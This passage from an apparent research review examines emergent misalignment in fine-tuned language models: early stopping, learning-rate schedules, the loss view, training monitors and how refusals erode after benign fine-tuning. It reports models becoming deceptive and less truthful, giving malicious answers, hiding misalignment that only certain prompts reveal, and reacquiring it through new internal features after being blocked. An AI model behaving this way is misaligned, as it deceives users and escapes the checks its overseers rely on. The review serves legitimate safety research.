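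In both studies, the narrow skill starts to appear before the broad misalignment. The studies differ in how much of the skill is left to learn when the misalignment begins, possibly because the models differ. DeepSeek-V3.1 had almost finished learning the skill at step 8, while the much smaller Qwen coder had not finished at step 40.

The measurements differ too. Betley and colleagues tracked the log-probability that the model gave to misaligned choices as well as the answers it produced, while Schreiber and Goldstein scored only sampled completions. If the probability of a harmful answer rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the log-probability rises a lot, but a few hundred sampled answers will probably look the same. Harmful answers may therefore already have been growing more likely at some of the checkpoints Schreiber and Goldstein counted as safe.

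### Two patterns of learning

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested their checkpoints on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common falsehoods. Training on insecure code made models less truthful in 13 runs, compared with seven that showed misalignment on the main test. In 11 of the 13, they found a checkpoint that had not yet become significantly less truthful. These checkpoints had, on average, 99 per cent of the final skill. They call this pattern "Solve-Then-Generalize", because the model learns the narrow task before the change spreads to other behaviour.

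In the other two runs, truthfulness fell as soon as the model began to learn the task, or sooner. The last safe checkpoint had 5.9 per cent of the final skill in one run and none in the other, so stopping early enough to stay safe meant losing almost all of the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein call this "Generalize-First". They suggest that the model learns something general, such as "be deceptive", and that insecure code follows as a special case.

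*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that models can learn a harmful task narrowly, but that the general solution, broad misalignment, is more stable and efficient. If so, training may sometimes reach the general solution first.

The pattern does not seem to be a fixed property of a model. Llama-3.1-70B was Generalize-First with one seed, but with the other it stayed truthful until step 32, by which point it had gained 93 per cent of its skill. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base also switched pattern between seeds. In its Generalize-First run, truthfulness dropped significantly soon after step 3, but the main alignment test showed no problem until after step 36. A developer using only the main test would have kept a checkpoint that was already less truthful.

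Five of the 11 successes are also weak evidence for a separate late stage of learning. In these five, the last safe checkpoint came at step 36 or later, so the loss of truthfulness became significant only at the very end. These may be borderline results that another sample of answers would have reversed.

### The learning-rate cut for GPT-4o

OpenAI's fine-tuning service returned only the finished model, so Schreiber and Goldstein could not test early stopping on GPT-4o. They tried to imitate checkpoints by splitting the data and training on one part after another, but small parts produced no measurable change and large ones skipped past the transition. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o once at 0.03 times the default learning rate. The alignment gap fell by 76.5 per cent, from 2.38 to 0.56 points, and the model kept 97.7 per cent of its task performance.

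The exact reduction is uncertain because Schreiber and Goldstein elsewhere give the gap at the default rate as 13.4 percentage points on the same benchmark. That would be 1.34 on the ten-point scale, which would make the reduction 58 per cent. The effect is large either way, and the small loss of skill implies that the default rate was far higher than this task needed.

They interpret the result as support for their view, since a slower run may end before the late harmful phase begins. Kim and colleagues' view predicts the same result because smaller steps do less damage. A run at the low rate with about 30 times as many steps would help to separate the two explanations. If the misalignment came back, the amount of training would be the better explanation; otherwise, step size would be. But a return wouldn't show whether the number of steps matters in itself or only through its effect on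 training loss, as Zhang and colleagues' schedule experiments suggest.

### What "safe" means

A checkpoint counts as safe in this study if the difference between the secure and insecure copies has a p-value of at least 0.05. A p-value that high shows only that the test did not detect a difference, and the test can miss larger differences when the scores are noisier.

DeepSeek-V3.1-Base ended one run with a gap of 1.34 points, which was not significant (p = 0.205). Qwen3-235B ended its two runs with smaller gaps, of 1.02 and 1.21, and both were highly significant. This rule therefore classifies Qwen3-235B as misaligned and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base as unaffected, even though DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had the larger gap. The p-value implies that DeepSeek-V3.1-Base would have needed a gap of about 2 points in that run to count as misaligned.

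Choosing the latest checkpoint that passes makes the problem worse. Each run has about eight checkpoints, which gives several chances for a misaligned one to pass by luck, and the search stops at the first that passes. Testing new samples from the chosen checkpoint would correct for this. A stricter rule would accept a checkpoint only if the data ruled out a gap larger than some small threshold. Under that rule, some of the safe steps in the table would probably move earlier, when the models have less of their skill.

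This objection is weak for DeepSeek-V3.1, where the final gaps are three to four points and both seeds give the same safe step. It is stronger for the runs that end with a gap of about one point.

### Bad medical advice

Early stopping was much less effective when Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice. All 12 models tested became significantly misaligned, including one with only 4 billion parameters, so the apparent size threshold is specific to insecure code. One model had no safe checkpoint. For the other 11, the last safe checkpoint came within the first four steps, when they had made an average of 38.6 per cent of their training progress and none had reached 90 per cent.

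This contrast with code is partly due to a change of measure. Schreiber and Goldstein measured progress by skill at the task for code, but by the fall in training loss for medical advice. A model can learn most of a skill while much of the fall in its loss is still to come, so the medical models may have learned more of the task than 38.6 per cent suggests. The safe steps are easier to compare, and they come much earlier in the medical runs than in the code runs.

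Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the difference to how closely the training data resemble the test. The benchmark directly measures disregard for human safety, and advice that endangers patients is already a form of it. If so, some of what the benchmark detects is the task itself, and no stopping point could remove it without removing the skill. Early stopping worked better for truthfulness, which is further from the task. Seven of the 12 models became less truthful. Six of these had a checkpoint that avoided the decline, and in four of the six that checkpoint kept at least 90 per cent of the progress on the task.

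Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found that misalignment began similarly early in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they tested every two steps. When trained on bad medical data, the model began to fabricate facts from about step 2 and to give malicious answers from steps 14 to 16, which was 3 to 4 per cent of the way through training. When it was trained on incorrect mathematics, malicious answers appeared only at steps 160 to 186 and stayed very rare. They propose using fabrication as a warning to stop training, but did not test whether stopping then leaves a useful model.

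### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

A model that passes the alignment test may still have learned to misbehave under other conditions. Schreiber and Goldstein checked this by giving early-stopped models system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) that told them, for example, to be evil. Results differed between the two models they tried. With the "evil" prompt, early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned completions 45 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the copy trained on secure code and 74 per cent for the copy fully trained on insecure code. Since the secure copy never saw insecure code, most of the early-stopped model's susceptibility to the prompt probably comes from fine-tuning in general.

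Qwen3-235B did worse, and early stopping seems to have hidden its misalignment more than prevented it. Under three hostile prompts, the early-stopped version was misaligned 43 to 48 per cent of the time, compared with 52 to 53 per cent for the fully trained model and 21 to 27 per cent for the secure copy.

Benign prompts can also have this effect. Betley and colleagues found that asking for answers as Python strings made every insecure-code model they tested more misaligned, including models that had seemed unaffected. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested GPT-4o models trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With 20 per cent insecure code, the models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time on the usual questions, but 22.3 per cent of the time when a system prompt asked for a code-like format. They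 did not study early stopping, but their result is a reason to include prompts that resemble the training data when testing a checkpoint.

The same problem limits attempts to repair a model that has trained for too long. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The models could then pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained code-related cues. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first found that about 40 examples of safe financial advice could realign a model. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths. Stopping before the misalignment forms therefore looks more dependable than repairing it afterwards, at least in models that behave like DeepSeek-V3.1.

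### Signals for when to stop

Testing every checkpoint with hundreds of sampled answers takes a lot of compute, so several groups have looked for a signal that takes less. Arnold and Lörch (2025) split the changes a model goes through during harmful fine-tuning into separate behaviours. Schreiber and Goldstein report that alignment makes up only about 3 per cent of the total change and worsens last, after changes in style and persona have peaked. This order fits the claim that there is time to stop training before alignment worsens.

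Arnold and Lörch also found a possible warning sign. The size of the gradient peaks well before the behaviour changes, according to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), which discusses their work. A developer can easily record this during training. However, Rao and colleagues saw no clear peak when they trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, apart from one near step 200 that they considered spurious. Another proposed signal, a sudden turn in the direction of the LoRA weights, appeared in the first phase of their training but not in later ones. Rao and colleagues conclude that such signals do not consistently track misalignment.

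Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, had more success with the model's internal activations. Before training, they find a direction d in activation space for each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. At checkpoint k they run 115 neutral prompts, average the activations to get hₖ, and compute how far the model has moved along each direction:

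Δsₖ = (hₖ − h₀) · d

A regression model then predicts the misalignment rate from the seven values. Nghiem and colleagues count a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6 per cent of its answers are misaligned. On datasets they had not used to fit the regression, the monitor missed 1.8 per cent of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0 per cent of the others. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it gave a warning at or before the checkpoint where the misalignment rate passed 6 per cent.

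The monitor takes little compute to run but a lot of work to set up. Nghiem and colleagues fitted it separately for each model, using 12 fine-tuning runs whose misalignment they had already measured. It may also need refitting when the training method changes. Under full fine-tuning, for instance, the overall movement levelled off by step 10, so its size no longer indicated how far the misalignment had progressed. The setup could be worthwhile for a company that fine-tunes the same model many times, but testing eight checkpoints directly is simpler for a single run.

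### Blocked misalignment returns

If continued training is what produces misalignment, one might instead block the mechanism and train for as long as necessary. *BLOCK-EM* tests this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The method first identifies 20 internal features that can switch misaligned behaviour on and off. It then adds a penalty to the training loss whenever fine-tuning strengthens the harmful side of these features:

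total loss = fine-tuning loss + λ × blocking penalty

In one-epoch runs on bad financial advice, the misalignment rate was 40 per cent without the penalty and 21 per cent with λ = 1,000. At λ = 100,000 it was 2.8 per cent, but 12 per cent of the answers were incoherent.

Misalignment gradually came back with more epochs, even under strong penalties. A model trained for two epochs at λ = 3,000 gave misaligned answers about 32 per cent of the time, most of the way back to the rate without blocking. The blocking penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the original 20 features had not reactivated.

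Further tests suggest that the model had learned another way to produce the same behaviour. The penalty acts at layer 20 of 32. Misalignment still returned when all later layers were frozen, so its return did not depend on changes there. Replacing the layer-20 activations with the original model's at each generated token brought the misalignment rate to zero. A new search at layer 20 also found other features that could control the behaviour, with about 60 per cent of the effect of the first set. When the penalty covered both sets, misalignment stayed lower in long runs.

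These results support part of Schreiber and Goldstein's view, because more training on the same data overcame a block that had worked for one epoch. But the unblocked model had already reached 40 per cent misalignment after one epoch, so the results do not show that misalignment appears only after the model has learned its task. The longer runs also kept the learning rate constant, and lowering it in the second epoch might have delayed the return of misalignment.

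## The view that the training loss reached decides, whatever the schedule

Lowering the learning rate and stopping early both leave the training loss higher than it would otherwise be. The remedies recommended by Kim and colleagues and by Schreiber and Goldstein might therefore both work because the model fits the fine-tuning data less closely. On this view, how misaligned a model becomes when trained on a given harmful dataset depends on the loss it reaches, and hardly at all on the learning rate or schedule used to reach it.

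Two earlier studies make this view plausible. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that a model's pretraining loss predicts its performance on other tasks, regardless of model or dataset size. Some abilities appeared only once the loss fell below a threshold. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024) found that, in LoRA fine-tuning, a linear function of the fine-tuning loss predicts forgetting well, where forgetting means how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original model. Safety was among the things the models lost.

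### The schedule experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on emergent misalignment by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with LoRA, for about 300 steps per run. They tried 29 schedules. Some used cosine decay, with or without restarts, after 5, 30 or 80 warm-up steps. The others used a cyclic mode (triangular, triangular2 or exp_range) after 5 warm-up steps. The peak learning rate was 10⁻⁵ or 3 × 10⁻⁵.

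They hoped that some schedule would lead to a different local minimum, in which the model gives risky financial advice but behaves well otherwise. Cyclic schedules are a plausible candidate because raising the learning rate could, in principle, push a model out of one solution and into another. *Cyclical Learning Rates for Training Neural Networks* (2015), which introduced the triangular modes, starts from the observation that raising the learning rate can hurt in the short term and still help later.

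To detect a better solution, Zhang and colleagues look for the largest gap in alignment score by which any run beats another with a higher loss, which they call the Max Score Difference. For example, suppose three runs end like this:

| Run | Training loss | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | 40 |
| B | 1.15 | 37 |
| C | 1.20 | 45 |

Run A has a lower loss than run B but scores 3 points higher, so this pair counts. Run C has a higher loss than both and scores higher, as the loss view predicts, so its pairs don't count. The Max Score Difference is therefore 3. It would be zero if alignment depended only on loss and the scores had no noise.

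The results depend heavily on how many test questions the score averages over. In this table, r is the correlation between training loss and alignment score across runs, and a positive value means that runs with a higher loss were better aligned:

| Question set | Questions | Max difference, alignment | Max difference, harmlessness | r (alignment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 24 | 14.43 | 15.72 | 0.44 |
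| Harmfulness | 50 | 9.08 | 9.55 | 0.35 |
| Harmfulness | 100 | 4.09 | 4.92 | 0.68 |
| Harmfulness | 320 | 1.49 | 2.14 | 0.84 |
| Everyday requests | 24 | 9.91 | 18.76 | 0.42 |
| Everyday requests | 50 | 6.95 | 10.18 | 0.30 |
| Everyday requests | 100 | 5.21 | 8.71 | 0.52 |
| Everyday requests | 200 | 4.13 | 4.05 | 0.51 |
| Original misalignment questions | 24 | 16.06 | 17.04 | 0.83 |

The 29 runs form 406 pairs, and the most favourable pair differed by only 1.5 points out of 100 on the full harmfulness set. The damage from fine-tuning was far larger. The runs averaged 48 for harmlessness on the original questions, while the closely related Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct scored at least 97 on each of those questions before any narrow fine-tuning.

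Zhang and colleagues attribute the large gaps on small question sets to sample size. They are probably right that there were too few questions, but random variation in the answers can't explain the gaps. Each model answered the 24 harmfulness questions 100 times each. Even with the widest possible spread of scores on a 100-point scale, an average over 2,400 answers has a standard error of only about 1 point, so a gap of 14 points is a real difference between two models on those questions. The runs seem to have differed in which questions they answered badly, with these differences mostly cancelling out over a broader set. Repeating one schedule with several random seeds would show whether such differences come from the schedule or from chance.

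Training loss accounts for about 71 per cent of the variation between runs on the full harmfulness set (the square of the 0.84 correlation), but only about 26 per cent on the 200 everyday requests. The view is therefore much better supported for answers to harmful questions than for ordinary conversation, although part of the unexplained variation on everyday requests may be noise.

### The logarithmic relation

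Zhang and colleagues also compared loss with misalignment outside the schedule test. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, its coding version and Microsoft's Phi-4 on a range of narrow datasets, including insecure code, bad medical advice and car maintenance advice. In most cases, misalignment grew roughly with the logarithm of the loss as the loss fell. As a formula,

score ≈ a + b ln(loss)

where a and b are constants for one model and one dataset. Every halving of the loss then costs the same number of points, 0.69b. If b is 15, the score falls by about 10 points when the loss goes from 2 to 1, and by another 10 when it goes from 0.2 to 0.1.

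The relation is clearer in some cases than in others. When Phi-4 trained on financial advice, the loss dropped quickly and then levelled off, leaving only a small range of losses in which to see a trend. Zhang and colleagues note in their slides that the scores fluctuate more at low losses. A logarithmic relation would by itself produce some of this fluctuation, because the score becomes more sensitive to loss as the loss falls. With b at 15, a change of 0.01 in the loss moves the score by 0.15 points when the loss is 1 and by 3 points when it is 0.05.

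In the schedule test, replacing the loss with its logarithm makes almost no difference. The correlation on the harmfulness set is 0.84 with the loss and at most 0.86 with its logarithm, probably because the final losses are so close together that the logarithm is nearly a straight line over their range.

The relation also doesn't transfer between datasets. A model can reach a low loss on secure code without becoming broadly misaligned, as the original controls showed. Zhang and colleagues give a less expected example with two datasets of chemistry answers to the same questions from a public question-and-answer site. One contained the most upvoted answers and the other the most downvoted. Both caused some broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. So the loss view can only apply to how far a model has learned a particular dataset, and the dataset still largely determines how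 that learning affects the model's behaviour.

### How little the schedules differ

Most of the 29 schedules probably trained the model in fairly similar ways, because they let the weights move by nearly the same amount. This makes the negative result less informative.

The consistent part of that movement grows with the sum of the learning rates, and the random part grows with the square root of the sum of their squares.

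Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, took small transformers that had learned an artificial grammar and fine-tuned them on data that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing rules, but their internal representations of those rules survived for much longer. Across three constant learning rates, from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁴, the curves for the change in behaviour coincided when plotted against steps times learning rate, and those for the loss of the representations coincided when plotted against steps times the square of the learning rate. Both quantities therefore seem to matter, but for different kinds of change.

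It is easy to work out both sums for schedules like those in the experiment. The calculation here is new and does not come from Zhang and colleagues' paper. Let the peak be p, the number of steps T and the minimum learning rate zero. Over a cosine decay, the cosine term averages to zero, so the average learning rate is p/2. Restarts don't change this as long as every cycle is complete. A linear warm-up also averages p/2, so with w warm-up steps the total is

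wp/2 + (T − w)p/2 = Tp/2

whatever the length of the warm-up. For a peak of 10⁻⁵ and 300 steps, that is 1.5 × 10⁻³. The table gives both measures, with cycles of 100 steps where a schedule repeats:

| Schedule | Peak | Sum of rates (10⁻³) | Root of summed squares (10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine decay | 10⁻⁵ | 1.50 | 10.6 |
| Cosine with restarts | 10⁻⁵ | 1.50 | 10.6 |
| 30 steps of warm-up, then cosine | 10⁻⁵ | 1.50 | 10.5 |
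| 80 steps of warm-up, then cosine | 10⁻⁵ | 1.50 | 10.4 |
| Triangular | 10⁻⁵ | 1.50 | 10.0 |
| Triangular2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.88 | 6.6 |
| Cosine decay | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.50 | 31.8 |

The first five schedules have the same sum and differ by only about 6 per cent on the second measure. Triangular2 is lower because its peaks shrink. The exp_range mode, which *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) describes as less aggressive than triangular2, would usually fall between the two triangular rows. A different cycle length or a minimum above zero would change the exact figures for the cyclic modes. Tripling the peak changes the totals far more than any change of shape does.

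Research on pretraining suggests that schedules with similar totals should also end at similar losses. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, model the loss during pretraining as

L = L₀ + A·S₁^(−α) − C·S₂

where S₁ is the sum of the learning rates so far, S₂ measures how much the learning rate has come down, and the other symbols are constants. They fitted the formula to runs of 20,000 steps with constant and cosine schedules. It then predicted the loss in 60,000-step runs under other schedules, including a cyclic one, with an average error of about 0.2 per cent. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) reaches a related conclusion in theory, for a simpler regression problem. If the sum of the learning rates is fixed, the schedule affects only how much noise remains in the weights at the end.

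Zhang and colleagues' training curves look much as we would expect from these results, though neither result is about short LoRA runs. Cyclic schedules with the same learning rate had very similar losses throughout, and the losses of the cosine runs differed early on but eventually converged.

If runs with the same peak learning rate end at nearly the same loss, the correlation of 0.84 may mostly reflect a difference between two groups of runs, one trained at 10⁻⁵ and the other at 3 × 10⁻⁵. The second group presumably reached a lower loss and became more misaligned. But its larger updates probably also moved the weights further, so Kim and colleagues' explanation would fit the same data.

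A better test would keep the sum of the learning rates fixed and change the size of the steps. For example, 100 steps at a constant 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 300 steps at 10⁻⁵ both add up to 3 × 10⁻³, but the random part of the movement is 1.7 times as large in the shorter run. If the two models were equally misaligned at equal loss, that would be stronger evidence for the loss view. They might well differ, since Rofin and colleagues find that the learning rate affects how much general ability a model keeps even at equal loss.

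Zhang and colleagues call the experiment diagnostic and say in their slides that they may not have found a meaningfully different minimum. The schedule test covers one model and one dataset, and all their fine-tuning used LoRA. They can't tell whether the runs ended in similar parts of the loss surface because they did not measure sharpness, which they name as a next step.

### A schedule that reduced forgetting

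An unusual schedule can make a large difference to what a model forgets. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, introduce a schedule called FINCH, which sets the learning rate according to the current loss:

learning rate = base rate / √(recent average loss)

with a cap of 5 × 10⁻⁵. When the loss is 2, the learning rate is 0.71 times the base rate. When the loss has fallen to 0.1, it is 3.2 times the base rate, unless it reaches the cap. The learning rate therefore tends to rise during a run, whereas most schedules lower it.

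Prashant and colleagues prove that one small step can increase the loss on old tasks by at most an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current training loss. Under a constant learning rate, this limit is highest at the start of training. FINCH keeps it about the same throughout.

They tested FINCH on tasks that the models initially did badly, such as learning facts about invented authors. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on that task:

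| Training method | New-task accuracy (%) | Average change on four general benchmarks | Change on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 83.5 | −9.6 | −13.9 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | −2.6 |

Standard fine-tuning with a small learning rate lowered general benchmark scores by an average of 1.5 points, but its new-task accuracy was only 65.8 per cent. Across two models and three tasks, FINCH reduced the total drop in general benchmark scores by 93 per cent, from 61.9 points to 3.9.

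This is strong evidence against the claim that schedules never matter, but weaker evidence against the loss view. Prashant and colleagues matched the runs on accuracy, and two models with the same accuracy can have quite different training losses. FINCH might reach 83 per cent with a higher loss than standard fine-tuning, so loss could still explain part of the difference. The runs' learning rates may also add up to different totals.

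Why FINCH works is also uncertain. The proof is for plain gradient descent, where a high loss allows a large gradient and so a large step. The experiments used AdamW, where step size depends much less on gradient size, so FINCH may work partly because it acts as a very long warm-up.

FINCH protects abilities largely unrelated to the new data, whereas the risky financial advice in Zhang and colleagues' experiment is itself an example of bad behaviour. A schedule could protect those abilities and still let a model learn the bad behaviour. Comparing FINCH with a cosine schedule at equal loss, with both runs trained on risky financial advice, would show whether FINCH also limits emergent misalignment.

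### Whether the loss view conflicts with the overtraining view

Schreiber and Goldstein's last safe checkpoints had, on average, 93 per cent of the final skill at writing insecure code. This may be weaker evidence than it seems that misalignment comes from something other than learning the task. Once a model writes insecure code nearly every time, its score can barely rise, but training can still lower the loss by making the target responses more probable.

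Because the relation is logarithmic, much of the misalignment can arise in that period. Suppose the alignment score falls by 10 points each time the loss halves. The loss falls from 1.6 to 0.4 early in a run, then from 0.4 to 0.1 over the rest. The first stage accounts for 80 per cent of the total fall in loss, and by its end the model may have learned nearly all of the measurable skill. But each stage contains two halvings, so each lowers the alignment score by 20 points. Half the misalignment would therefore arise after the task seemed finished, even though it depended only on the loss.

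Schreiber and Goldstein measured progress in the medical runs by loss, and those runs fit this account fairly well. The last safe checkpoints came after 4 to 72 per cent of the fall in loss, depending on the model. If they had measured the code runs the same way, the 93 per cent figure might have been much lower. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also reports that code vulnerabilities appeared only slightly before broader misalignment.

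However, a purely gradual relation between loss and misalignment does not explain all the results. In the example, half the damage comes in the first stage, whereas DeepSeek-V3.1 showed almost no alignment gap at step 8 and a gap of about 3 points by the end. Perhaps the test missed a small early change, or misalignment appears only once the loss falls below some threshold, as some abilities do in pretraining. Differences between seeds are harder to explain. The last safe step for Qwen3-235B came twice as late with one seed as with the other, though the loss at a given step probably differs much less between seeds. The significance test that defines a safe step may account for some of the difference in safe steps.

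The two views make clearly different predictions about a model that keeps training after its loss has stopped falling. Misalignment should keep growing if extra steps do harm in themselves, and stay level if only the loss matters. Phi-4's runs on financial advice would be a good test, because their loss levels off early. Until someone checks, either view leads to much the same advice for a developer, which is to stop training once the model is good enough at its task, even if the loss could go lower.

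## The view that the shape of the loss surface decides

Training loss describes a model at a single setting of its weights, but any later fine-tuning changes those weights. Two models that refuse harmful requests equally well could therefore differ in how much further training they can take before they stop refusing. The fourth view is that this difference comes from the shape of the loss surface, which is the loss as a function of all the weights.

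During fine-tuning, the optimizer's path depends on the shape of the fine-tuning loss surface. How quickly refusals disappear depends on a second surface, such as the negative log-probability of refusing a set of harmful prompts, which the optimizer does not use during benign fine-tuning. A model can be in a flat part of one surface and a steep part of the other.

### Sharpness

Close to a minimum, the gradient is nearly zero, and a small movement ε of the weights changes the loss by about

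L(θ + ε) − L(θ) ≈ ½ εᵀHε

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its largest eigenvalue, λ, is the usual measure of sharpness. Moving a distance d in the steepest direction raises the loss by ½λd². For example, the loss 50a² + 0.5b² has eigenvalues of 100 and 1. Moving 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by 0.5 along a but by only 0.005 along b.

The Hessian is too large to compute for a language model, so researchers often use the Fisher matrix instead:

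F = E[∇log P(y | x) ∇log P(y | x)ᵀ]

Computing the Fisher matrix F requires only first derivatives. The matrix measures how fast the model's answer probabilities change as the weights change. For a small weight change Δ, the KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) between the old and new probabilities is about ½ΔᵀFΔ. When the model's probabilities match the data, the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss.

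### Sharpness-aware minimization

Foret and colleagues introduced sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) in 2021 to steer training towards flat regions. *Flat-RLVR* (2026), which applies SAM to reinforcement learning, gives its aim as

min over θ of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε) ]

The inner part finds the worst loss within a distance ρ of the current weights, and the outer part lowers it. Finding the exact worst point would take too long, so each step approximates it with two gradient passes, as *Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes:

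1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights and move uphill by ε = ρg/‖g‖.
2. Compute the gradient at this worse point, return to the original weights, and take an ordinary step using the second gradient.

With a = 0.01, b = 1 and ρ = 0.05 in the example above, the first gradient is (1, 1), so ordinary training would push equally in both directions. The second is about (4.5, 1.0), so SAM pushes much harder in the steep direction. This makes it hard for training to settle in a narrow valley, and it tends to end in a wider one. Each SAM step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary step.

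### The rescaling objection

In 2017, Dinh and colleagues argued in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* that sharpness can change without any change in what a network does. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by u and then by v, with the loss (uv − 1)². Any pair with uv = 1 is a perfect solution, and its sharpness, measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, is 2(u² + v²). This is 4 when u = v = 1 and about 200 when u = 10 and v = 0.1. Both networks compute the same function, so the fifty-fold difference in sharpness can't affect how they generalize.

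Kwon and colleagues addressed this objection in 2021 with Adaptive SAM (ASAM), which measures each weight's movement relative to the weight's size. A change of 1 per cent in u then counts the same whether u is 1 or 10, and the two networks above have the same measured sharpness.

The objection matters most when researchers compare models whose weights differ in scale, and less when they compare one model before and after a short fine-tuning run. In 25 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, AdamW can move a weight by only about 0.00125, which is too little to rescale a layer much.

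### The safety basin

The idea that safety has its own landscape goes back to *Navigating the Safety Landscape* by Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024). They moved the weights of four open chat models in random directions, scaling each movement to the size of the layer to avoid the rescaling problem, and measured ASR on 80 AdvBench prompts. All four models kept refusing within some distance of their original weights, a region the paper calls a safety basin. Beyond that distance, they stopped refusing almost immediately. Scores on three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, changed more gradually.

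At the edge of the basin, a model could stop refusing harmful requests before its output became nonsense. When Llama-2-7B-Chat's weights were moved in one random direction by a quarter of each layer's size, the model still solved an arithmetic problem correctly but also began a tutorial on creating computer viruses. After the same movement in the opposite direction, it still refused. At twice the distance, it produced nonsense in both directions.

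A basin with a flat floor and a steep edge has low sharpness in the middle, so sharpness at the starting point doesn't show how far away the edge is. Peng and colleagues proposed a score, VISAGE, that averages a model's safety over many random movements of its weights. Llama-2 scored higher than Vicuna, another 7-billion-parameter chat model, and had a slightly lower attack success rate after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples (85.2 per cent against 89.2). This is weak evidence that the score predicts which models will stay safe after fine-tuning, because it comes from only two models and both lost nearly all their refusals.

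Kim and colleagues, who use the safety basin to explain their learning-rate results, ran a similar test with Gaussian noise. The model's refusals disappeared at a standard deviation of 0.004 per weight, while its usefulness declined only slowly. They also plotted the loss of Llama-2-7B-Chat around its original weights and found a wide, smooth surface for benign prompts and a narrow, steep one for harmful prompts.

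Differences in scoring may explain part of the contrast. A refusal is scored yes or no and depends largely on the first few words of the answer, so a small shift in probabilities can flip many answers at once, while a ten-point usefulness score can fall gradually. The loss of refusals is still a practical danger, because a developer who checks only usefulness would not notice it.

Random noise is also a poor imitation of fine-tuning. Noise of 0.004 per weight moves a model with 6.7 billion weights a distance of about 330 (0.004 times the square root of 6.7 billion). Kim and colleagues plot fine-tuned models whose ASR reaches about 40 per cent within a distance of only about 6. If they measured distance in the usual way, fine-tuning does serious damage after moving the weights about a fiftieth as far as the noise did. The direction of movement must then matter a great deal, and the basin's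 width in random directions is weak evidence of its width in the direction that fine-tuning takes.

### How refusals sharpen after 100 benign examples

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues examine the directions that matter for refusals. They train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct further on either 256 or about 10,000 examples of explicit refusals. The resulting models give no unsafe answers on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful instructions. Full fine-tuning on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples then raises their attack success rate to between 59.6 and 85.7 per cent.

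To measure sharpness, they compute the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal for each of 100 harmful prompts. They build a Fisher matrix for each weight matrix in each layer and take the Fisher matrix's largest eigenvalue. For comparison, they do the same with correct answers to 100 questions from SciQ, a science test.

Before safety training, the curvature for refusals was already concentrated in fewer directions than the curvature for science answers. The top direction accounted for 49 per cent of the measured total for refusals and 27 per cent for science. Safety training then lowered the sharpness for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. After training on the 100 benign examples, the middle layers became flatter still, but sharpness rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's output projection, the matrix that writes the feed-forward block's result into the model's main stream of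 activations. In a model trained on science answers, the equivalent rise for those answers was 1.2-fold.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still detects harmful requests, but that detecting them no longer leads to a refusal. Two of their findings fit this explanation. Ten safety examples restore the refusals, and in the model's intermediate layers the signal for refusing still grows after fine-tuning, but the signal for complying grows more.

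Another of their tests is weak evidence about where in the network the damage occurred. They copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one at the first word of the answer, which restored 96.9 per cent of the preference for refusing. But those activations contain nearly everything that determines the next word, so copying them would restore the refusal wherever the damage was.

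The loss of refusals may also have caused part of the rise in sharpness. Guo and colleagues compute their Fisher matrix from a fixed refusal text, and the gradient for a text grows as the model assigns it a lower probability. For a single token with probability p, the gradient with respect to the token's own score is 1 − p. If p falls from 0.99 to 0.967, the gradient grows 3.3-fold and its square, which enters the Fisher matrix, grows about 11-fold. A model that has become less likely to refuse will therefore tend to look sharper on this measure, whatever the cause. The same effect could account for much of the hundredfold flattening during safety training, which made refusals very likely.

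Lower confidence in refusals can't easily explain the whole pattern, though, because it would tend to raise the measured sharpness in every layer, and the middle layers became flatter. The fact that the change was concentrated in the last layers is therefore better evidence for Guo and colleagues' account than the size of the increase.

### Fine-tuning with ASAM and LoRA

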